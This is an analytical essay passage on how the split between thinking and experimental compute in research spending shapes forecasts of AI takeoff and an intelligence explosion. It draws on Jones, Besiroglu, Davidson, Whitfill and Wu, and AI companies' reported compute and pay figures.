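The drug would reach the end of its trials only 1.5 times as fast. If the company spends a third of its research money on experiments, the 1/e² formula gives a ninefold rise in progress per dollar. Both figures can be true. Suppose one in ten of the drugs that enter trials now succeeds, and better thinking raises the success rate to three in ten. The same number of trials then yields three times as many drugs. If the company also spends its savings on three times as many trials, it gets nine times as many drugs, though each still takes eight years.

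Money can shorten some of the waiting. Suppose the Phase 3 trial needs 600 patients, enrolls 30 a month, and follows the last patient for 16 months. Enrollment takes 20 months, so the whole trial takes 36. With three times as many hospitals, enrollment would take about 7 months, but follow-up would still take 16, so the trial would take about 23.

The waiting matters most when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. A company can test nine drugs at once, but it can't run nine studies at once if each builds on the last. Cost shares are therefore a better guide to how much a field will discover over 50 years than to how much it will discover in the first five years after thinking becomes cheap. In this example, five years is too short for a company to take a new drug from the first idea to the end of its trials.

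### When a high capital share speeds growth

Besiroglu and colleagues use capital's share of research spending to reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. In their model, the economy grows faster when research depends heavily on capital, because an economy can build more machines as it gets richer, while population size limits the number of scientists. More machines make each scientist more productive, which makes the economy richer still and pays for more machines.

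In the long run, the growth of ideas in this model is

growth of ideas = (k + l) / (1 − k − φ) × growth of the workforce

Here k is the percentage by which 1 percent more capital raises the rate of new ideas, and l is the same for researchers. The number φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects new discovery. When a budget is divided well, capital's share of spending is k/(k + l). Besiroglu and colleagues set l at 0.4 and φ at 0.5. With these values and a workforce that grows by 1 percent a year, a capital share of 5 percent gives annual growth of about 0.9 percent, and a share of 35 percent gives about 2.2 percent.

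They collected data on 151 computer vision models from 2012 to 2021 to estimate what the share would be if scientists adopted deep learning, the kind of AI that trains large neural networks. They compared each model's performance with the computing power it used and its authors' skills, which they inferred from publication records. The results implied that a well-run project should spend 29 to 44 percent of its budget on computing. Their preferred estimate is that American productivity would grow by 2.1 to 2.4 percent a year if all research became like this, or 1.7 to 2 times the average from 1948 to 2021.

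Their university figures for equipment spending appear to be about double what they should be, as discussed earlier, but this hardly affects the result. Halving the starting share from 6 to 3 percent lowers the model's long-run growth from 0.90 to 0.85 percent.

A much more important assumption is that the elasticity of substitution is 1, which means that adding capital can raise research output without limit. Besiroglu and colleagues tested this with their data and obtained estimates very close to 1, compared with 0.5 in Jones's examples. Their estimates are for substitution between computing power and researchers in two computer vision tasks, while Jones's figure is for substitution between members of research teams. Neither figure measures how easily experimental inputs such as mice can substitute for biologists.

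The two models also cover different periods. Jones treats a large share of unimproved equipment as a constraint because a laboratory with a fixed budget cannot wait for society to build another accelerator. Besiroglu and colleagues describe an economy that has had decades to build them. A field that needs many experiments could therefore gain little from abundant cognitive labor at first and much more later, if it can run those experiments in parallel.

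### Davidson's takeoff model

Forecasters use similar shares to estimate the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from partly useful to far beyond human ability. *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson, 2023) models a feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI software and computer chips, which makes AI more capable. The model has separate equations for software research, hardware research, and the production of goods and services. Each includes a share of tasks that only capital can do.

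| Activity | Share of tasks done by capital |
|---|---|
| Software research | 0% |
| Hardware research | 30% |
| Goods and services | 50% |

Davidson based the 50 percent on labor's share of world income, which is about half. The 30 percent for hardware research is close to Jones's one-third and somewhat below the non-labor shares of 36 and 43 percent in the two semiconductor industries described earlier.

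None of these shares includes bench work. Davidson acknowledged that the model ignores physical labor, since every task in it is either cognitive or done by capital. He considered this simplification tolerable because even manual jobs involve a lot of thought, such as when a plumber works out what is wrong before fixing it. But a technician who spends the day loading silicon wafers into a test machine would count as a cognitive worker whom software could replace.

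The shares affect how soon AI speeds things up. In the simplest version of the model, AI's contribution to growth is

(1 − capital share) × share of cognitive tasks AI does × growth of AI computing power

where computing power is adjusted for better algorithms. If that grows by 100 percent a year and AI does half of the cognitive tasks, it adds 50 percentage points to the annual growth of software research effort, 35 points for hardware research and 25 points for goods and services. Davidson calculated that AI would contribute more than the expected increase in human investment once it did about 25 percent of the cognitive tasks in software and hardware research. For spending on chips, which depends on the wider economy, the threshold was about 45 percent, mainly because of the higher capital share.

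This version assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. If equipment stayed the same, a hundredfold increase in cognitive work would raise hardware research effort 25-fold. With Jones's θ of −1, research effort would rise only 3.3-fold. The two models have almost the same capital share, so nearly all of this difference comes from θ.

Davidson's full model has milder bottlenecks than Jones's. In Davidson's model, unlimited cognitive work would raise the output of goods and services only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed fixed. With a capital share of 50 percent, that corresponds to a θ of −0.5. Davidson assumed that research was less constrained than this. Even with a θ of −0.5, unlimited cognitive work would raise hardware research effort 11-fold with the same equipment, so the model's ceiling on that effort must be higher than 11-fold.

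His reason was a thought experiment about copying the smartest human minds into computers and running billions of them at 100 times normal speed. He thought this would speed up research a great deal, but would increase the supply of houses and meals much less without new technology. It is plausible that research would speed up more than ordinary production, but that doesn't justify choosing an 11-fold ceiling for hardware research over a threefold one. Someone who considered how long those minds would have to wait for a chip factory to finish a test batch might have chosen a lower number.

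*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary, reports a median date of 2045 for AI that could do all cognitive work, based on the assumptions of the time. The median time to get there from AI that could do 20 percent of that work was 3.6 years. These forecasts predate several years of rapid progress in AI and are now mainly of historical interest.

By setting the share for software research at zero, the simulation treats improving AI programs as pure thought, although researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Davidson noted that the simulation left out this bottleneck, and said the bottleneck would start to matter if AI researchers became so productive that software doubled in efficiency every few weeks.

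## Computing power as the experimental input in AI research

Davidson's simulation left out trials such as training a model to test a new way of filtering its training text. Under the strict definition of experiment, these trials are only computation. But they serve the same purpose in AI research as experiments do in other fields, because researchers often can't predict how a large neural network will behave without running it.

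Forecasters pay particular attention to AI research because AI systems could do it themselves. If the research took only thought, each generation of AI could speed up the development of the next using computers a company already owns. If it also takes many experiments, a shortage of computing power could slow the process however capable the systems become.

### Separating trials from training and serving

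AI companies use computing power, or "compute", to serve customers, to carry out the final training runs that produce released models, to run trials of new methods, and to run AI systems that do research work such as writing code. Experimental compute is the compute used for trials of new methods. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes this kind of work as running trials at various scales, generating artificial training data, and training models that a company never releases.

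Companies rarely report experimental compute separately, so analysts estimate it by taking a company's total spending on research compute and subtracting the estimated cost of its final training runs.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute from investor documents that journalists had seen. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on serving customers and $3 billion on training. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of actual spending. It then added the $3 billion for training, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research compute, and reached a total of $5 billion.

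Epoch AI estimated that the final training run of GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in early 2025, used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives $130 million, and the high ones $1.2 billion. For most other models, Epoch AI started from the number of arithmetic operations. A run of 10^25 operations, on chips that can do 10^15 a second but average a quarter of that speed, takes 11 million chip-hours, which cost $22 million at $2 an hour.

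OpenAI's final runs cost roughly $480 million in total. Denain and Wu later made similar estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies that published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Share for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 77.4% |
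| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 87.7% |

The finding that final runs account for a minority of spending is fairly secure. If OpenAI had spread its research compute over three years instead of two, the final runs' share would be 8 percent. If GPT-4.5 alone had cost $1.2 billion, its share would still be under a quarter. MiniMax's figure is the least certain because about 40 percent of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

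These figures are shares of spending. Trials account for a smaller share of the operations performed, because chips sit idle more often during them, while researchers wait for results or fix bugs.

The last column is also an upper limit on experimental compute, because it includes compute used by AI systems that do research. That use was probably small in 2024. But according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This spending is recorded as compute, although it pays for thinking rather than experiments. The split between labor and non-labor costs is already a poor guide to experiment in other industries, and it will become a worse one in AI as software takes over more of the staff's work.

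OpenAI's compute budget has also grown greatly, so the 2024 proportions may no longer hold. Epoch AI put the company's research compute at a projected $9 billion for 2025 and reports that it committed to about $50 billion of compute for all purposes in 2026.

### Pay against compute

Calculating a cost share requires figures for both compute and pay. Epoch AI collected these from share-sale documents for MiniMax and Z.ai, and from press reports for Anthropic. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these figures and the shares for final runs above.

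| Company | Period | Pay | Research compute | Pay as a share of the two | Other research compute as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $48 million | $142 million | 25% | 58% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $72 million | $183 million | 28% | 63% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | At most $2.9 billion | $4.1 billion | At most 41% | Unknown |

Labor accounts for about 70 percent of research spending in American business as a whole, and 80 percent at software publishers. The AI companies reverse those proportions. The true labor share at MiniMax and Z.ai is probably even lower than in the table, because the pay figures cover all employees, including salespeople. Anthropic's $2.9 billion also includes costs other than pay.

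The 58 and 63 percent cost shares for experimental compute are rough estimates. Counting all of the two companies' other expenses, except the cost of serving customers, as research would lower the shares to 40 and 53 percent. Counting only half of the pay and none of the other expenses as research would raise them to 66 and 73 percent. Even the lowest share, 40 percent, is above the middle estimate of 33 percent for experiment at chemical companies, and that estimate included pay for bench time.

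One of the inputs must be wrong, because MiniMax cannot have spent $142 million on research compute in nine months and $141 million in the full year that includes those months. If the $142 million covers a full year, pay's share rises from 25 to about 31 percent, still less than half the business average. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models.

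Anthropic, a much larger company, began to publish its accounts with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 ahead of a planned sale of shares. According to Sacra, a company that researches private firms, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss imply total operating costs of about $17.5 billion, so compute made up 56 percent. Subtracting roughly $2 billion for matching donations leaves at most 32 percent for pay. The compute total includes the cost of serving customers, so these percentages are not shares of research spending.

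Judging by the AI companies' figures, Davidson's zero for software research looks far too low as a share of costs. If experimental compute is 60 percent of research costs and Jones's θ is −1, free and unlimited thinking would speed up research only 1.7-fold with the same compute, or 2.8-fold if the company spent all its savings on more compute.

### What lists of AI research tasks count

O*NET lists 15 tasks for computer research scientists. One of them, analyzing problems and developing solutions "involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) instead lists more than 60 specific tasks in six categories.

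Of the six categories, "Run" comes closest to carrying out experiments. It includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large groups of chips working, and keeping the service for customers reliable. Treating this one category as experiment would give experiment 17 percent of tasks, but that number means little because it includes work on the customer service's reliability and leaves out the cost of the compute.

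Epoch AI drew up the list to track automation. Its researchers split a task in two if AI seemed likely to automate the parts at very different times, and they divided work that requires scientific judgment into especially small tasks. They rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. A rating of 4 means that AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. The ratings are the researchers' opinions. The list describes how people now do the work, and an AI system might skip some tasks, such as writing a memo for colleagues.

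Anthropic has a list of its own. As Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, describes it, the company divided its model research into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. By this measure, the share of research that AI carried out with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 percent in early 2026 to 26 percent in August, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

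The 26 percent figure is closer to a share of time than a share of tasks because of how it is weighted. It measures who leads the work, not how much of the work is experiment. Anthropic looks far more automated when measured by code, since Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code by May 2026.

Weighting by staff time also becomes awkward as automation proceeds. Suppose tasks that AI leads used to take 26 of every 100 staff hours and now take 2.6. Updated weights would cut their share to about 3 percent, although AI would be doing just as much of the research. The old weights would keep their share at 26 percent. Neither set of weights would show whether the company is short of compute for its trials.

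### Two answers from the same four companies

The effect of a compute shortage would depend on how well thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure this at leading AI companies. They assembled 27 annual observations from 2014 to 2024 for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

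Their method relies on prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with compute will buy much more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change the mix. In the first version of their method, the elasticity of substitution is the percentage change in compute per employee for each 1 percent change in wages relative to the price of compute.

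The second version replaces raw compute with the number of trials a company could run at close to the size of its best model. That number is the company's research compute divided by the compute used to train that model. If the best model takes ten times as much compute as its predecessor, so does each full-scale trial.

An invented company shows how far apart the two versions can be. Its employees earn $1 million each in both years.

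| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 10 | 20 |
| Research compute, in units | 100 | 1,000 |
| Price per unit | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Units needed for a full-scale trial | 100 | 1,000 |
| Price of a full-scale trial | $10 million | $50 million |
| Spending on pay | $10 million | $20 million |
| Spending on compute | $10 million | $50 million |

In the first version, the price of compute halves relative to wages and the company uses five times as much compute per employee, so the elasticity is ln 5 / ln 2, or 2.3. In the second, a full-scale trial becomes five times as expensive but the number of trials per employee only halves, so the elasticity is ln 2 / ln 5, or 0.43.

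The gap was even wider with data from real companies, where Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 in the first version and −0.10 in the second. An elasticity cannot be negative in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra full-scale trials.

Pay falls from 50 to 29 percent of the invented company's research spending under either version, so it is impossible to tell from the company's accounts alone which version is right. The next table starts from year two and keeps compute fixed while the amount of research labor grows.

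| Research labor | Rate of progress, elasticity 2.3 | Rate of progress, elasticity 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.26 times | 1.15 times |
| 10 times | 2.7 times | 1.27 times |
| 100 times | 15 times | 1.29 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.29 times |

The cost share determines the effect of a very small increase, which is the same in both columns, but not how quickly the gains run out.

Whitfill and Wu also worked out what this means for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster with a fixed amount of compute. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion can happen as long as the AI workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find. If it is below 1, the number of trials that the compute allows limits progress, however large the workforce gets. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that human researchers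 alone could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

### Weaknesses in both estimates

Neither number is reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for most companies and years. They assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. Epoch AI later estimated that everything other than final training runs cost about nine times as much as the final runs.

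If the assumed ratio of research compute to training compute is wrong by the same factor in every observation, the estimated elasticity doesn't change. But the estimate can be wrong if the ratio changed over time. In the second version, the ratio is the number of full-scale trials, so assuming a constant ratio fixes that number for the whole decade. The second estimate is in effect based on changes in the number of employees, with no information on how many trials they ran. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the assumption could make this estimate badly wrong.

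The first estimate depends on the method used to calculate compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but one alternative method lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, with a margin of error that includes 1. Using only data from 2020 onward gives 1.49. The second estimate stayed near or below zero in every check.

While compute became cheaper, companies also raised more money and came to believe that larger models would work better, so they might have bought far more compute even at a constant price. The first version counts that growth as substitution. There is also statistical evidence against this version. If raw compute were the right input, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. The wage data are also patchy, with many figures coming from job advertisements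 and salary websites, and the headcounts include people who do no research.

### Choosing better trials, or smaller ones

One argument for an elasticity above 1 is that researchers choose which trials to run. *Pseudocode for the model*, a set of rough notes for a takeoff simulation, uses a simple representation of skill at choosing, often called research taste. A team with a taste of 10 considers ten random ideas and tests the one with the most expected progress for the time it takes.

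The value of taste then depends on how much ideas differ, and would be zero if all ideas were equally good. Suppose one idea in ten would bring ten units of progress and the rest would bring one each. A team gets an average of 1.9 units per trial if it chooses at random, 6.9 if it picks the best of ten ideas, and almost exactly 10 if it picks the best of 100. In this example, taste can therefore raise progress at most about fivefold with the same compute. The simulation uses a distribution without a fixed maximum, so better taste can keep increasing progress there.

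Better researchers might also learn more from small trials. AI researchers already train a series of small models and extrapolate the results to larger ones. If they could learn as much from a trial a thousandth of the size, the same computers could run a thousand times as many trials. Whitfill and Wu's second version allows for this, but treats the benefit as constant. An AI system that kept getting better at extrapolation would ease the compute bottleneck in a way their estimate misses. Chan and colleagues add that researchers could use methods that need less compute, or find some improvements without any trials.

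The case for full-scale trials is that some methods work well only in large models. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains at high levels of compute but relatively small ones at low levels. A team that tested it only on small models might have rejected it. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that methods for the main stage of training improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest. Over five years, those rates would compound to gains of about 8-fold for small models and 98-fold for the largest.

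A full-scale training run can also last three months or more. The takeoff notes assume that AI shortens the time needed to design, program and analyse a trial, but not the machine's basic running time.

This disagreement matters more because the AI workforce could be so large. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. If the total compute for experiments stayed the same, each researcher would have about a thousandth as much for trials and would have to make up the difference with taste and extrapolation.

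Some of these arguments apply only if compute stays fixed, but so far it has grown. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a company's experimental compute triples every year, full-scale trials may never stop its progress, even if they slow it.

### Measurements proposed in 2026

In Tadepalli's paper, dated October 27, an intelligence explosion occurs in 49 percent of simulations run under different assumptions about AI progress. The model includes compute for running AI researchers but none for their experiments, an omission Tadepalli calls critical. If experiments were an essential input in fixed supply, with an elasticity below 1, none of the simulations would accelerate indefinitely, because the model also assumes that ideas get harder to find. The 49 percent estimate therefore assumes that experiments don't hold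 research back.

In a paper dated September 15, Cunningham and colleagues include experimental compute but try to avoid needing the elasticity. They ask how much research effort increases when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point increased research effort by at least 15 percent. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, after a gain of about 16 points on the index since early 2025. That is 9 percent a point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the reported productivity gain is too high.

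The shortfall is larger when labor makes up a small share of research costs. If employees account for 28 percent of those costs, as at Z.ai, making them 9 percent more productive adds only about 2.5 percent to research effort. This estimate excludes anything AI contributes without the staff. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each point to keep growing.

The 15 percent threshold also depends on each input's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that staff and experimental compute have each roughly tripled every year. Compute for running AI researchers has recently grown much faster, but they assume that its share of spending is still low, so they use threefold growth for research inputs as a whole. If compute for running AI researchers instead took 30 percent of research spending and grew tenfold in a year, while other inputs and the efficiency of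 AI methods still tripled, research would be yielding less per unit of input, and the threshold would rise to about 20 percent. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share. Cunningham and colleagues found estimates of how research compute divides between final runs and everything else, but no data on spending to run AI researchers.

They ask companies to publish spending on staff, experimental compute and AI research labor separately. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring this disclosure. Such accounts would replace the guesswork in the cost shares above, but a single year's accounts would not be enough to distinguish between the two columns of the invented company's table.

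Like Jones, Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring the elasticity directly. In their proposal, companies would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute. Because that would be expensive, they offer two cheaper options. Companies could use AI labor in place of people, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

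The survey is easy to run, but the change it describes is too small. In the invented company, managers would have to distinguish a 26 percent gain from a 15 percent one. If the survey described a tenfold increase in researchers instead, the answers would be 2.7 times and 1.27 times as much progress, a difference managers might notice even though none of them has led a team that large.

An experiment with AI labor could test changes that large. The benchmark by Peng and colleagues, in which AI agents try to improve a small language model, already has most of what such an experiment needs. A company could vary how long the agents think and how many processors they have for trials. To learn whether the result holds for the largest models, it would have to repeat the test with models of several sizes and see whether the benefit of extra thinking shrinks as the models grow.
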